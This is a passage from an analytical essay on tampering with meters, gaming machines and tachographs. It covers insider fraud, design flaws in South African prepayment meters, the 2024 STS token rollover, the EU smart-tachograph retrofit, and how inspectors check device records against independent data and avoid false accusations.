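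At American Coin, the alleged cheating favoured the operator. The company had more than 1,000 gaming machines in Las Vegas bars and shops, making it Nevada's fourth-largest business of its kind. The Las Vegas Sun's *Accomplice in slaying of slot programmer gets 10 years* reports that American Coin's programmer, Larry Volk, told the authorities that the company's operators had instructed him to alter the chips in video poker machines to prevent the largest payoff. Investigators alleged that 300 machines had been altered.

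Players had little chance of noticing. The largest payoff in video poker is normally for a royal flush, which comes up about once in 40,000 hands. Someone who plays 2,000 hands in an evening would expect one every 20 evenings, so a long wait would seem like bad luck. Anyone with records from all the machines could have noticed much sooner. If each of the 300 machines dealt 1,000 hands a day, they should have produced seven or eight royal flushes a day, and a week without any would have been overwhelming evidence.

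Volk exposed the scheme. The owners surrendered their gaming licences and agreed to a $1 million fine in February 1990. That October a gunman killed Volk, who was due to be the star witness in the case against them. One of the three owners, Frank Romano, maintained his innocence until he died in 2012, according to KNPR's *American Coin* (2013). The Las Vegas Sun reports that nobody had alleged he took part in altering the chips.

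### Authorised access

| Case | Who altered the devices | Why checking the seal would not have helped | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta, about 1,000 meters | Enemalta technicians | They resealed the meters without visible traces | Tip-offs, then a pattern by installer and date |
| Puerto Rico, perhaps 10 percent of meters | Utility staff and the manufacturer's former staff, according to the FBI | They used the technicians' port without opening the meter | The utility's suspicions and the FBI's confidential sources |
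| Ron Harris, number of machines unknown | Inspectors, unknowingly, with a regulator's laptops | The inspection itself installed the code | A suspicious keno win |
| American Coin, allegedly 300 machines | The operator's own programmer | The company controlled access to its machines | The programmer |

Insiders probably don't account for most tampering. Inspectors in Cyprus found 2,373 tampered meters in 2008, more than in Malta, but these look like thousands of small offences rather than one large case. But one corrupt technician with the right tools can alter hundreds of devices. The customer needs no skill and is less likely to be caught, because the work looks official. In Becker's sum, the insider lowers *p*, the probability of detection, and turns *c*, the cost of tampering, into a price the customer can negotiate with the insider.

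Rules about who may open a device are therefore only a partial defence. In Victoria, an unauthorised person who removes or tampers with a slot machine's interface board faces up to two years in jail, according to the VGCCC. This should discourage venue staff, but a licensed technician can open the machine without raising suspicion. Prepayment meters had a similar weakness at the point of sale. *Monitoring and Metering* reports that vending staff found they could set the price of electricity on one make of meter so low that it would run almost forever.

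Corrupt insiders can be caught because they usually repeat the offence and leave a record each time. Enemalta identified its corrupt installers by grouping suspicious meters by who had fitted them. It could have done this earlier by testing a random sample of each installer's work. The method depends on keeping the records away from the people they might incriminate. A former casino executive told the Las Vegas Sun that casinos can lose track of which employees have access to their slot-tracking software, and that some employees who steal can erase the transactions or signals that would have alerted auditors.

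## Design flaws, ageing keys and replacement in the field

Some tampering requires no skill or corrupt technician, because people can discover a fault in the device by accident. South Africa's prepayment electricity meters had several such faults. *Monitoring and Metering* describes one make that went to maximum credit whenever the supply voltage fell from 220 to 180 volts. Children in Soweto noticed this during an ordinary voltage drop and soon began shorting the overhead lines to cause more drops, which credited all the meters in the neighbourhood.

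Nobody had tested the meters for voltage drops, because the specification didn't require it. The environmental standards came from developed countries, where the electricity supply was steadier. The manufacturer had to remove and reprogram 100,000 meters, which almost bankrupted it. Fines would have been little use. One person tampering with the power line could fill innocent neighbours' meters with credit, so excess credit was no evidence against a household.

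Lightning exposed a different design flaw. When storms destroyed meters, customers complained and got credit for whatever they said they had not yet used. Some then began damaging their meters with mains electricity to imitate a lightning strike. On one make, destroying the circuitry under the token slot gave unlimited credit, which was worth more than a claim, because the designers had in effect chosen to leave the supply on after a fault.

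Other errors were in the software. One meter allowed refunds, but a copy of the refunded token still worked. Another stored only the serial number of the last token, so a customer could recharge it forever by entering the same two tokens in turn. Anderson concludes that the actual breaches came from blunders like these, which people found by chance and then exploited. He also concludes that only prolonged field testing reveals many of them. This is one engineer's account of one programme, but he worked on it, and laboratory testers would have had no obvious reason to try most of these things.

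### Stolen vending machines

To sell a token, a vending machine needs the secret key of the customer's meter. In the early South African system, each neighbourhood had its own machine, usually in a local shop, which held a master key called the vend key, $K_V$. Encrypting a meter's identity number under the vend key gave the key for that meter:

$$K_{\text{meter}} = \{\text{ID}\}_{K_V}$$

The machine therefore didn't have to store a separate key for every home. But anyone who stole it could make correctly encrypted tokens that meters across the whole neighbourhood would accept, and criminals did this in competition with the utility. The utility generally had to change the key in every local meter to stop such a "ghost vendor". Crime syndicates were still running a few stolen machines when Anderson wrote in 2020.

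Utilities limited the damage by storing a credit balance in the machine's security chip. Each sale reduced the balance, and the operating company sent a number to restore it only after the shop had banked the cash. A thief could then sell no more than the remaining balance. The utilities later replaced the machines with online sales points that get their tokens from a central server. The server was introduced in 2007, and by 2020 it was selling tokens directly to seven million customers and also through about 10,000 sales points.

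Anderson considered centralisation the main way to prevent large-scale fraud. It solved the problem of stolen machines, but it also concentrated the power to make tokens for millions of meters in one place. Eskom (2025), South Africa's state electricity company, reports that a forensic investigation found that its online vending system had been compromised to generate illegal tokens in bulk. Eskom concluded that this was possible only through collusion between its own staff and outsiders. Insiders with access to the central system could reach customers across the country, rather than the single neighbourhood a stolen machine could serve.

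Eskom suspended the staff, tightened access to the system and began looking for a replacement. It also admitted relying too heavily on a single outside company, and started returning management of the vending keys to the STS Association, the industry body responsible for the token standard. By the end of March 2025 the number of illicit tokens had fallen significantly, but the new controls were not yet completely effective. SAnews' *'No new breaches' on Eskom vending system* (2026) reports that Eskom said in January 2026 there had been no further breaches.

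### The counter that ran out in 2024

Prepayment meters on the common standard also had an expiry date. According to the STS Association, each token carries the time of its creation, counted in minutes from 1 January 1993, which the meter uses to reject tokens it has already accepted. The count has 24 binary digits, so it can last

$$2^{24}\ \text{minutes} = 16{,}777{,}216\ \text{minutes} \approx 31.9\ \text{years}$$

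The count in the tokens ran out on 24 November 2024. In later tokens it would start again from zero, so the meters would reject them as old.

To prevent this, customers or technicians had to enter special tokens that changed the meter's key and restarted the count from 2014. The new count should last until November 2045. Restarting the count without changing the key would have let customers reuse their old tokens. The key change also shut out the remaining stolen vending machines, which held only old keys.

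Daily Maverick's *Security by design and planned evolution* (2026) presents the rollover as a deliberate safeguard that forces utilities to renew their keys. Anderson, who helped design the system, calls the date limit a compromise that "did come back to bite us". The designers had to fit everything into a 20-digit token. They considered counting time in two-minute steps, which would have added another 31 years, but this would have made it awkward to sell several tokens for one meter at the same time. Anderson's explanation of the limit's origin is more believable, though the forced renewal did have security benefits. He expected the rollover to cost utilities hundreds of millions.

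The first difficulty was finding everyone who had to act. The STS Association's *Chairman’s Report* (2024) counted 1,922 users of vending-key groups, mostly utilities, whose meters needed resetting. Six months before the deadline, the association had failed to notify 21 percent of them. In South Africa, the DCoG and National Treasury's *Joint Circular on the Standard Transfer Specification (STS) and Token Identifiers (TID)* (2024) asked mayors to treat the work as urgent, because customers would be unable to buy electricity if their meters had not been reset.

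South Africa had about 12 million of these meters. Three weeks before the deadline, an official estimated that over 90 percent had been reset and 8.5 percent had not, according to the Parliament of South Africa's *COGTA committee concerned about looming deadline* (2024). The 8.5 percent would be about a million meters, but the same statement also mentions "over 300 000" without explaining the difference. The official thought most of the outstanding meters might be ones nobody was buying tokens for, including tampered and illegal meters. Municipal staff could not enter some areas to reset meters.

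On the morning of the deadline, more than a million of Eskom's own meters still needed the change, according to Engineering News' *Eskom finalises technical breakthrough enabling it to extend deadline for meter conversions*. Three days later, Eskom (2024) announced that it had converted all 6.91 million of its prepaid customers and corrected the records of another 341,000, for a total of 7.25 million. Only about 5.5 million of these, or 76 percent, were buying electricity with the new keys. "Converted" presumably meant that Eskom had changed the customer's entry in its own system, since it was still asking people to come in and have their meters dealt with.

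The other 1.7 million were "zero buyers", who have a prepayment meter but buy no tokens. Some of their homes may be empty. Others have a bypass, so the deadline did not affect them. An expiring key therefore affects only the customers who still rely on the interlock.

The deadline prompted about 400,000 zero buyers to start paying. Eskom gave the rest until 13 December to come forward, with fines where its staff found tampering. Some of the new payers had probably been using tokens from illegal vendors, which no longer worked, while others may have feared disconnection. Utilities elsewhere could also reset meters that had missed the deadline, because the STS Association kept the necessary key-change tokens available for a limited time. A meter would accept no new credit until it was reset.

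The key change did not end the trade in illicit tokens. *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft* (Mawson, 2026) reports that Eskom still expects losses from tokens produced in the 2024 vending breach, and can't estimate how many exist or have already been used. A token made with an old key should not work in a meter that has changed to a new one, so the remaining tokens were presumably made with the new keys or are for meters that nobody has reset. Changing keys stops a thief who has the old keys, but not an insider who can use the system that holds the new ones.

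Eskom's non-technical losses fell from R7.07 billion to R6.60 billion in the year to March 2026. This is weak evidence that the key change worked, because the change took place in the previous financial year and the losses also include illegal connections and bypasses. Eskom is now replacing meters with smart ones that can help detect illicit tokens, but it installed 24 percent fewer than its target of 800,000 that year. It had earlier blamed delays on intimidation and violence against its installation teams.

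### Ageing encryption in tachographs

Encryption can also become weaker without any fault in the device. The EU required digital tachographs to have a security certificate, which sets how much expertise and computing power an attacker should need. The first generation signs its records with 1,024-bit RSA keys, which were adequate when the rules were written. As computers and methods of attack improved, the encryption fell below the level the certificate required. This probably contributed little to everyday fraud, because magnets, simulated gearboxes and borrowed cards work without breaking any encryption.

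The smart tachograph uses stronger algorithms, but these don't protect trucks that still have older units. Prepayment meters have the same problem. Daily Maverick reports that the token standard has replaced its older algorithm with a 128-bit one, but this doesn't change the meters already installed.

Software is easier to replace than hardware, and second-version smart tachographs are built to make updating simpler. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists two models whose software workshops must update for security reasons:

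| Model | Vulnerable versions | Replacement | Update mandatory from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental DTCO 1381 4.1 | Software 04.01.26 | Software 04.01.41 | 15 July 2026 |
| Stoneridge SE5000-8.1 | Revisions B to E | Revisions F to I | 1 September 2026 |

Both models are second-version units, the kind that haulage firms had just paid to install. The deadline for each vehicle is its next periodic inspection, which the law requires at least every two years. A Continental unit that a workshop inspected on 14 July 2026 could legally run the vulnerable software until July 2028. This spares the owner an extra workshop visit but leaves a known weakness in some trucks for two years.

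### Paying to replace a sealed device

The EU's smart tachograph retrofit is the best-documented case of owners having to buy a new sealed device for vehicles they already had. The requirement applied to vehicles operating outside the country where they were registered. Those with analogue or older digital tachographs needed the second-version smart tachograph by 31 December 2024, and those with the first smart version needed it by 18 August 2025. A firm that bought a truck in early August 2023 could have to replace its tachograph within about two years.

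No exact count of the vehicles has emerged. The European Commission's March 2024 note, *Retrofit of smart tachograph v2 in vehicles operating in a Member State*, estimated several hundred thousand for the first deadline and several hundred thousand more for the second. The Commission also thought that close to 80 percent could get the new device at an inspection they needed anyway. That share is reasonable if inspections are spread evenly over two years and about 60 percent of the vehicles were in the older group. All the newer vehicles would have an inspection before their deadline, but only two-thirds of the older ones would, because they had 16 months.

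The plan depended on firms using their first opportunity, and many did not. The International Road Transport Union (IRU, 2024) surveyed 897 respondents, mostly haulage and coach companies, between August 2023 and February 2024. It estimated that they had replaced between 0.4 and 2 percent of the relevant tachographs, compared with 25 percent at an even pace. They had not scheduled replacements for 28 percent of the tachographs that were due for calibration.

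Workshops turned down a third of firms' requests for the new device. The reasons included a lack of tachographs, parts and qualified staff, full appointment books, and older vehicles that were incompatible with the new equipment. Among respondents who gave a price, the average was €1,626 per vehicle and the median was €1,500, with prices ranging from €395 to €8,000. If the total was between 600,000 and a million vehicles, replacement at the average price would cost roughly €1 billion to €1.6 billion. One French company expected to pay €112,500 to refit 75 of its 88 tractor units.

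National hauliers' associations gave more detail in the same presentation:

| Country | Vehicles to retrofit | Position in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | About 100,000 | About 1,000 workshop sites, but wiring problems in older vehicles |
| Netherlands | 90,000 | 7,159 done by April, or 8 percent |
| Portugal | 45,000 | 27 installers and repairers, average cost €2,000 |

The timetable that the Portuguese association called "materially impossible" was probably difficult rather than impossible, judging by the association's own numbers. Each installer would have had to fit about 1,700 vehicles at four hours each. Two mechanics doing nothing else could complete those nearly 7,000 hours of work in two years. But installers had other work, and the vehicles did not arrive at an even pace. Only two brands of the new tachograph were on sale, and Stoneridge had stopped selling its model for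 a time because of technical problems. In the Netherlands, some vehicles spent several days in the workshop, and several firms gave up on retrofitting for the time being.

The shortage had started with new trucks, which needed the second version from 21 August 2023. Manufacturers were late in supplying it, and IRU warned that tens of thousands of new vehicles could be stuck. IRU's *EU Commission offers reasonable grace period given tachograph 2 shortage* (2023) describes how member states were allowed to give trucks registered before the end of 2023 until August 2025 to change. By March 2024 the manufacturers were telling the European Commission that supply was no longer an issue. The Commission was more worried that firms were letting inspections pass without replacing the old device.

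Both explanations are probably right, but for different months. In 2023, firms could not buy the devices because they did not exist yet. Once the devices arrived, firms still had little reason to hurry, since buying early meant paying sooner for equipment whose main purpose was to supervise them. Waiting also turned out to be fairly safe. Busworld Europe's *Two months grace period for tachograph retrofitting* (2024) reports that, eight days before the first deadline, the Commission recommended that countries impose no sanctions until the end of February 2025.

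IRU's *EU trucking companies meet smart tachograph deadline after delays* (2025) announced that firms had met the final deadline for trucks, after a transition that had "almost failed". IRU represents those firms and gave no count of vehicles. The claim is still plausible for most trucks on international routes, because an inspector can easily see which tachograph a truck has, and a truck ordered off the road earns nothing.

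Since 1 July 2026, vans over 2.5 tonnes have also needed the device for international freight. It costs around €1,000 before installation, and manufacturers had not prepared many vans for it. Trans.INFO's *He fitted a tachograph early and German inspectors fined him anyway* (2026) describes a Polish owner who had the device installed in April to avoid the queues. German inspectors fined him €250 because his driver wasn't using it, although the EU did not yet require him to have one. Under German rules, drivers must use a tachograph if the vehicle has one. Other operators said they were waiting until the last weeks before the deadline for this reason.

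Trans.INFO's *Germany fines first vans without smart tachographs after new rules take effect* (2026) reports that, less than a week after the new rule took effect, German inspectors on the A7 motorway found three vans without a tachograph, fined the drivers and stopped them from continuing. The article does not give the number of vans checked, so the three cases are weak evidence of how many owners had complied.

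### Whether the retrofit reduced tampering

No published measurement shows whether the retrofit reduced tampering. EU Reporter's *Stronger and more unified enforcement of EU rules in international road transport* (2025) credits the second version with "greater anti-tampering resistance", but gives no figures. There are good reasons to expect some effect. International trucks now have satellite positioning that can be checked against the gearbox signal, and inspectors can screen them by radio. The retrofit also took about two years, compared with the 14 years Anderson gives for the change from analogue to digital.

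But the new device cannot identify the person using the card in its slot. Many of the retrofitted units probably lacked satellite authentication at first, and two models needed security updates within 13 months of the last retrofit deadline for trucks. The retrofit also excluded trucks that never leave their own country, according to *Smart Tachograph 2*, guidance from Ireland's Road Safety Authority (RSA). A firm could therefore keep an easily manipulated tachograph in a truck that did only domestic work.

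The domestic trucks could have served as an imperfect comparison group, since long international journeys create more pressure to break the driving limits. The retrofit also brought hundreds of thousands of old tachographs into workshops, where mechanics could have examined a random sample, with their sensors and wiring, for signs of tampering. Owners who booked their own appointments could have removed a defeat device beforehand, so the sample would have given only a minimum estimate of how common tampering was. The European Commission asked member states only to remind workshops and firms of the deadlines.

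## Checking the device against independent records

Inspectors still need to check whether new tachographs are recording accurately. They can do this without opening the device, by comparing its record with one the owner does not control. If a tachograph shows a truck parked at noon but a motorway toll booth charged it then, one of the records is wrong. British inspectors used the simplest version of this method, with a map as the second record, when they caught drivers whose tachographs showed only 600 km after the 800 km trip from Dundee to Southampton.

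An inspector can make this comparison without knowing which part someone tampered with, or whether the driver bypassed the device altogether, so the method still works when the technology changes. *Monitoring and Metering* reports officials' view that digital tachographs made defeat devices harder to find but left unrealistic journeys about as easy to spot as before. However, a disagreement between the records doesn't show which is wrong or who is responsible, and agreement proves little if the owner supplied both.

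### Tolls, cameras and paperwork

European countries check trucks against different independent records. Italian authorities use toll-booth data to prosecute drivers whose average speed exceeded the limit. The calculation needs only the distance between two booths and the time the truck took. Anderson adds that trucks are often parked just in front of the booths, presumably because their drivers are waiting for their average speed to fall. These drivers avoid prosecution but lose the time they gained by speeding.

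Dutch inspectors prefer to visit the haulage firm and audit its delivery documents, timesheets and fuel records. The firm holds these papers, so they are less independent than toll data. They are still useful because the customer and the fuel company have their own records of the same events, which may contradict a false one. A firm can also keep its papers out of the inspectors' reach. In Anderson's example, a driver working between France and the Netherlands leaves his documents at a French depot. In Germany, fleet management systems combine tachograph data with fuel, delivery and payroll data, and the road charge for heavy trucks adds another source of data.

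Britain relies on number-plate cameras. Anderson describes a strategy of checking a sample of logged journeys against the camera database and looking more closely at firms where the two disagree. DVSA (2024), the agency that inspects commercial vehicles in Britain, reports using the national camera data to find "impossible journeys", in which a truck has travelled too far or too fast. It then sends inspectors to intercept those trucks instead of waiting for them to pass a check site. It has not said how many trucks it intercepted or how many of them had false records.

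Suppose two cameras 500 km apart photograph the same truck. The journey takes 5 hours 33 minutes at a steady 90 km/h, and the law requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, so a lone driver needs at least 6 hours 18 minutes. If the truck took 5 hours 40 minutes, the driver either went too fast or skipped the break, unless a second driver legally took over. Most cameras can't establish whether that happened, as the Scottish case of the borrowed card showed. Sightings over a whole day are more useful for finding hidden driving, because if a truck keeps appearing for 20 hours, one driver can't have done all the driving and taken the required daily rest.

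The move to digital tachographs also left inspectors with less to compare against toll receipts and delivery notes. A paper chart held a continuous speed trace, from which an experienced inspector could often work out a truck's route. The driver card has limited memory and stores less detail.

### Fault logs from the rest of the truck

A modern truck records its movement in systems other than the tachograph. ITS International's *Slovenian police get smart with truckers* (2012) describes how Slovenia's traffic police began to read those records. When somebody makes the tachograph record a standstill, other systems still receive signals that the truck is moving. The truck's computer stores the conflict as a fault, often with the time it occurred.

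The police connected diagnostic equipment to trucks they found suspicious. In most cases they found many faults, usually from late evenings and nights when the drivers were supposedly resting. Danijel Kumberger, the officer who described the method, argued that a parked truck with a sleeping driver should not produce such errors. A single fault would be weak evidence, since a parked truck can have electrical trouble, but repeated conflicts over whether the truck was moving are hard to explain innocently. The police gave no figures, and they examined trucks they already suspected, so the account doesn't show how often the method works.

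These logs are also in the owner's truck, and they are independent only until someone with access to the truck's electronics clears them. They were probably useful in 2012 mainly because people who fitted defeat devices had not thought about them. A device like the concealed switch that German police found, which also disabled the anti-lock brakes, might leave such faults behind.

A second record can also make people more willing to admit an offence. Kumberger said that drivers became "very co-operative" once the police had read the logs. *Haulier faces licence revocation after director admitted tachograph fraud* reports that, in the Somerset case of the former employee's card, the director denied the offence when investigators interviewed him but later accepted it.

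### Company premises and the roadside

Most independent records are easier to check in an office than at the roadside. In 2021 and 2022, EU inspectors found 3.81 offences per 100 working days checked at company premises, compared with 2.11 at the roadside, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). These figures cover tampering and all other offences, including missed breaks and long driving days that the tachograph recorded correctly.

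The Commission concluded that checks at premises are more efficient than roadside checks. They cover more of each driver's work, an average of about 68 working days per driver compared with 19 at the roadside. An inspector with 68 days of records can notice a missing week, and missing driving-time records made up 35 percent of the offences at premises, compared with 19 percent at the roadside. But the offence rate is per working day checked, so it doesn't show how many offences an inspector finds in an hour, and inspectors may choose to visit firms with poor records.

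Inspectors found about 0.49 recording-equipment offences per 100 working days at premises and 0.23 at the roadside, but the premises checks' advantage comes almost entirely from the Netherlands. Without the Dutch inspections, the premises figure falls to about 0.1, less than half the roadside rate. Premises checks still found more offences of all kinds, at roughly 3.2 against 2.1. Outside the Netherlands, then, they were better at finding illegal hours and missing records than at finding faulty or manipulated equipment, which makes sense because the truck is usually away from the premises.

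The European Commission's staff paper shows how much the comparison varies between countries. The rates below are offences of all kinds per 100 working days checked.

| Country | Roadside | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.64 | 16.80 |
| Poland | 3.71 | 17.90 |
| Cyprus | 4.23 | 17.03 |
| Austria | 7.70 | 0.83 |
| Greece | 11.51 | 0.04 |
| Slovenia | 44.67 | 0.66 |
| EU | 2.11 | 3.81 |

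Greek drivers' compliance looks almost 300 times better in their employers' files than on the road. Their behaviour is unlikely to explain this gap. A more plausible explanation is that Greek inspectors examine the files superficially or visit firms with few problems. The value of a visit to the premises depends on how well the inspector compares the records there.

### Fewer people trained to read the records

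Comparing records takes trained officers and equipment, and the EU reported declines in both between 2019-2020 and 2021-2022. The number of officers trained to analyse digital tachograph data fell 15 percent, from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of units of analysis equipment fell 36 percent, from 13,031 to 8,336. (The staff paper gives the earlier equipment figure as 13,067.) The total number of officers involved in checks rose from 54,679 to 60,040, so the trained share fell from 37 to 28 percent.

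The European Commission called this a continuous trend of decreasing enforcement capacity. The trend may be real, but the national counts are inconsistent. The Netherlands reported 200 officers involved in checks but 300 trained officers, and Denmark, Finland and Slovakia also reported more trained officers than officers involved in checks. Italy and Portugal together reported more than 29,000 officers, fewer than 2,000 of them trained. If one large country changed how it counts its police, the EU total could change by thousands.

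The fall in equipment is harder to dismiss because it is so large. There was one unit for every 8,400 working days that inspectors checked in 2019-2020, and one for every 13,400 in 2021-2022. Inspectors also checked a smaller share of all working days, 4.7 percent in 2021-2022 compared with 6.3 percent in 2015-2016, although both figures are above the legal minimum of 3 percent.

### Screening trucks by radio

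The smart tachograph's radio link is meant to help the remaining inspectors choose which trucks to stop. An antenna beside the road or on a patrol vehicle reads a short message from each passing truck, which inspectors use to pick out suspicious ones. Trans.info's *80 trucks checked in 20 minutes. Southern European services test new equipment* reports that second-version tachographs can send up to 25 items of data, compared with 19 for the first version. The data include a missing driver card, a power failure, conflicting signals about whether the truck is moving, and daily and weekly driving times. An inspector has to stop and examine the truck before anyone is fined.

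Remote checks are fast. Italian police screened up to 80 trucks in 20 minutes in a test on the motorway between Florence and Bologna. In Germany, Trans.info reports 750,000 remote checks in 2023 and a million between January and October 2024. BALM, the federal office that carries them out, reports more than 1.25 million for the whole of 2024. By comparison, German inspectors of all kinds stopped about 713,000 vehicles in the whole of 2021 and 2022.

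The German figures don't include a hit rate, which matters more. Two sets of results from 2025 and 2026 come closer to providing one. *Road Transport Administration Begins Remote Tachograph Monitoring Using New Devices* (2026), from Bulgaria's Ministry of Transport and Communications, covers two days of checks in February and March 2026, after the country's inspectors received seven antennas. They examined 108 trucks and buses and found 27 violations, of which 15 concerned tachographs or working hours, or about 14 per 100 vehicles. The offences included driving without a card and using someone else's, but the ministry listed no defeat device.

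The results don't establish the ministry's claim that the antennas make inspections significantly more effective, because they lack a comparison, such as the offence rate among trucks that the same inspectors stopped at random on the same days. Bulgaria has long reported one of the lowest offence rates in the EU, so 14 per 100 vehicles could be a large improvement there but unremarkable elsewhere.

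The other results come from a week of joint inspections in 13 countries in November 2025. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* reports 368 vehicles checked, 376 infringements and 56 checks that found nothing wrong. If these numbers covered the same vehicles, 85 percent would have had at least one infringement. But only eight countries supplied the number of infringements and seven the number of clean checks, so the true share could be much lower. The infringements also include missing documents and illegal employment. Inspectors selected some of the trucks with radio readers, but the agency gave no separate result for those trucks.

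German experts found a complex manipulation device on one truck's tachograph that week. The agency doesn't say whether the radio message had pointed to it. One such device among 368 vehicles is too little evidence to estimate a rate, especially since other countries may have found others that the agency didn't describe.

Radio screening is also limited because, unlike toll and camera data, its message comes from the tachograph itself. If a driver has deceived both of the tachograph's motion sources, the message will be clean. The roadside inspector can independently confirm only that the truck is moving. A truck that passes the antenna at 80 km/h while its tachograph reports a resting driver is plainly suspicious, but this check works only if the defeat device is on at that moment. The antenna can't recognise a borrowed card either, so to catch the Bulgarian driver who was using one, an inspector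 presumably had to compare the card with the person in the seat.

Britain's results also show that better targeting doesn't guarantee more detections. DVSA (2026) reports that in 2025-26 its roadside teams stopped more high-risk vehicles than low-risk ones for the first time. Its targeted checks found 28,837 serious defects and traffic offences, above its target of 28,000 but down from 31,824 the year before. The teams may have stopped fewer vehicles, or operators may have improved. The total also includes bad brakes and worn tyres, so it doesn't measure tampering.

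### Balancing the electricity on a street

An electricity utility can calculate its non-technical losses for a single street, with the feeder meter as the second record:

$$\text{missing} = F - W - \sum_i M_i$$

Here *F* is the feeder meter's reading, *W* the estimated loss in the wires and *M* the reading of each customer's meter.

Suppose 30 homes each use 10 kWh a day, for a total of 300 kWh, and one home's meter hides half of its use. The customers' meters then add up to 295 kWh. If the wires lose 12 kWh, the feeder meter shows 312 kWh. A utility that knew the wire losses exactly would find 5 kWh missing, which is under 2 percent of what the homes used. But if its engineers can say only that the wires lose between 6 and 18 kWh, the estimate of missing energy ranges from −1 to 11 kWh, and the utility can't tell whether anyone is stealing.

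Collecting more days of data doesn't solve this, because an error in the estimated wire losses recurs every day. Energy balancing works much better when many homes on a street have altered meters than when only one does. If ten of the 30 homes had altered meters, close to the share that Cyprus's auditor general estimated, 50 kWh would be missing. That is 17 percent of the total, far more than any likely error in the estimated wire losses.

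Smart meters improve the comparison because every reading can cover the same half-hour, which removes the noise from hoarded tokens and misdated readings that Anderson complained about. The utility can also see how the gap changes during the day. If a meter records only half of a home's use, the missing electricity rises and falls with that customer's readings, while losses in the wires follow the load of the whole street. Over several weeks, this difference may be enough to identify the home. It would not identify a heater on a cable that bypasses the meter, because the heater's use would have its own pattern.

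Utilities can also compare a customer's metered consumption with their past consumption. The altered meters in Puerto Rico typically cut bills by 50 to 75 percent, a drop that is easy to see. But honest customers' consumption also drops when a child leaves home or the family installs solar panels, and a customer whose meter was altered from the beginning shows no drop.

#### What detection programs achieve in the field

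Researchers have written many programs to detect theft in smart-meter data, often testing them on records with simulated theft added. High scores on these tests can be misleading when fraud is much rarer in practice than in the test records. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of altered meters and 5 percent of unaltered ones. If half of the test records are fraudulent, about 95 percent of the meters it flags will be altered. In a city with 10,000 meters, of which 1 percent are altered, the same program would flag 90 altered meters and 495 unaltered ones. If inspectors visited every flagged meter, only about 15 percent of visits would find tampering.

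Few utilities seem to publish field results, meaning the share of flagged meters that technicians found to be altered when they opened them. In Malta, 95 percent of the tests on suspicious meters confirmed tampering, but that figure doesn't measure how well software can find theft in consumption data. Enemalta had tip-offs and a list of what each installer had fitted, which are much stronger leads than an odd pattern of use.

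### Reading gaming machines from a distance and on site

A central monitoring system gives the regulator a copy of each machine's takings that the venue can't edit. It is less useful as an independent record because the figures come from the machine itself, so if somebody has altered the game board, the regulator receives the altered figures.

The regulator can still compare the machine's records with figures the operator doesn't control, such as the takings of similar machines nearby, which Italy's financial police used to choose their targets, or the share of bets that the approved game should return to players in the long run. The second comparison can reveal altered odds, such as missing royal flushes, but it misses a board that fails to record nine games in ten, because the recorded bets and winnings shrink together and their ratio stays the same.

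Machines outside the network send no records to compare, so inspectors have to examine them in person. *Rigged slots and illegal devices in the bar* (Gentile, 2019) describes a case from Recale, near Naples, where the financial police found three working slot machines with no connection to the state's network. They attached tablets to the game boards and read them with software from the customs and monopolies agency. This confirmed that somebody had altered the machines so that they did not record how much customers played. The missing connection was enough to show an offence, and the software added evidence of deliberate tampering. But with no record of the games, the police still had to investigate how much money the machines had taken.

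This software checks the board itself, while a seal inspection checks only the compartment around it. Using it requires trusting whoever writes and maintains it. In Nevada, Ron Harris used the laptops of the gaming regulator he worked for to install a cheating program.

### False alarms and false accusations

All of these comparisons will sometimes flag honest people, and even a low error rate can flag many of them. If one in 100 of Germany's 1.25 million remote checks in 2024 had raised a false alarm, inspectors would have had 12,500 compliant trucks to consider stopping. New equipment may add to the false alarms for a time. Bukowiec (2025), a secretary of state at Poland's infrastructure ministry, wrote that hauliers had been reporting malfunctions in second-version smart tachographs, and that the ministry had asked the two largest manufacturers to explain them.

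A false alarm at the roadside delays a driver, but the consequences are more serious when a utility or a prosecutor treats an alarm as proof. MaltaToday's *Two acquitted over meter tampering, court urges more caution from police* describes two such cases. In the first, prosecutors accused a man of stealing almost €4,000 worth of electricity by bridging his meter, which showed signs of surge damage. He said lightning had struck it and he had reported the damage. A court-appointed expert found that the meter was faulty and that nobody had tampered with it. Prosecutors had also charged him with complicity in corrupting a public official, without any evidence that an official was involved.

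In the other Maltese case, the meter was in a shared room, every resident of the building had a key, and Enemalta's witness could not confirm that the meter belonged to the accused. Enemalta estimated the stolen electricity from the consumption it registered on the day it changed the meter, assuming that he used 22.3 units every day for five years. Nobody had checked whether his consumption was regular or whether he had owned the same appliances throughout. The magistrate thought such an estimate might be good enough for a civil claim but not for a criminal conviction. This distinction is sensible and applies to most of the comparisons described here, because a gap between two records can justify an inspection or a corrected bill without being strong enough evidence for a prison sentence.

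British curfew tags show the problem with relying on a device that the accused can't examine. Courts order some offenders and suspects to wear these tags on the ankle so that a contractor or the police can check whether they stay at home at night. *Monitoring and Metering* describes several tampering cases in which Anderson served as an expert witness. In 2013 he examined the logs of a woman convicted of shoplifting whose tag indicated that she had left home on several evenings. The logs contained many false alarms. Power cuts explained some of them, but many had no good explanation.

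The contractor, Serco, supplied the tags, ran the call centre and brought the prosecutions. Its expert came from a subcontractor that had helped design the system. The defence asked the court for the tag, a set of equipment to test, and the false alarm statistics. Serco then dropped the case. About 20,000 people in Britain may be wearing a tag at any one time, so if each tag raised one false alarm in 1,000 days, there would be 20 false alarms every day.

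Some terrorism suspects wore heavier tags with satellite positioning, which tended to break off after about six months. The authorities treated the breaks as tampering and imprisoned the men. Three of them won acquittals after the government refused to let experts examine its evidence. In another case in 2014, Anderson and a colleague in materials science suspected that ordinary wear was causing fatigue fractures in the part that held the strap. The court had them and a research student fitted with tags. The student's tag survived several days of prayer, but Anderson's broke when he caught it on a radiator, and his colleague's broke after he played football in it.

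The company operating the tags had said that the material was not liable to fatigue, and the government would not reveal what it was. A test of a fragment identified it as a polycarbonate that does suffer fatigue fractures. A broken strap was therefore poor evidence of tampering, although the test doesn't prove that fatigue broke the suspect's own tag, and a knock against a radiator is a different kind of failure. The court eventually freed him. The specification had required the tag to withstand a pull of 50 kg, but a single pull doesn't test how the plastic behaves after months of wear.

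## What fines, licence loss and prison achieved

Catching one offender discourages others only if the penalty outweighs what they expect to gain. Becker's sum shrinks to one line if the cost of the tampering itself is left out. Tampering then pays on any day when

$$g > p\,P$$

Here *g* is the gain per day, *p* the chance that inspectors catch that day's tampering, and *P* the penalty.

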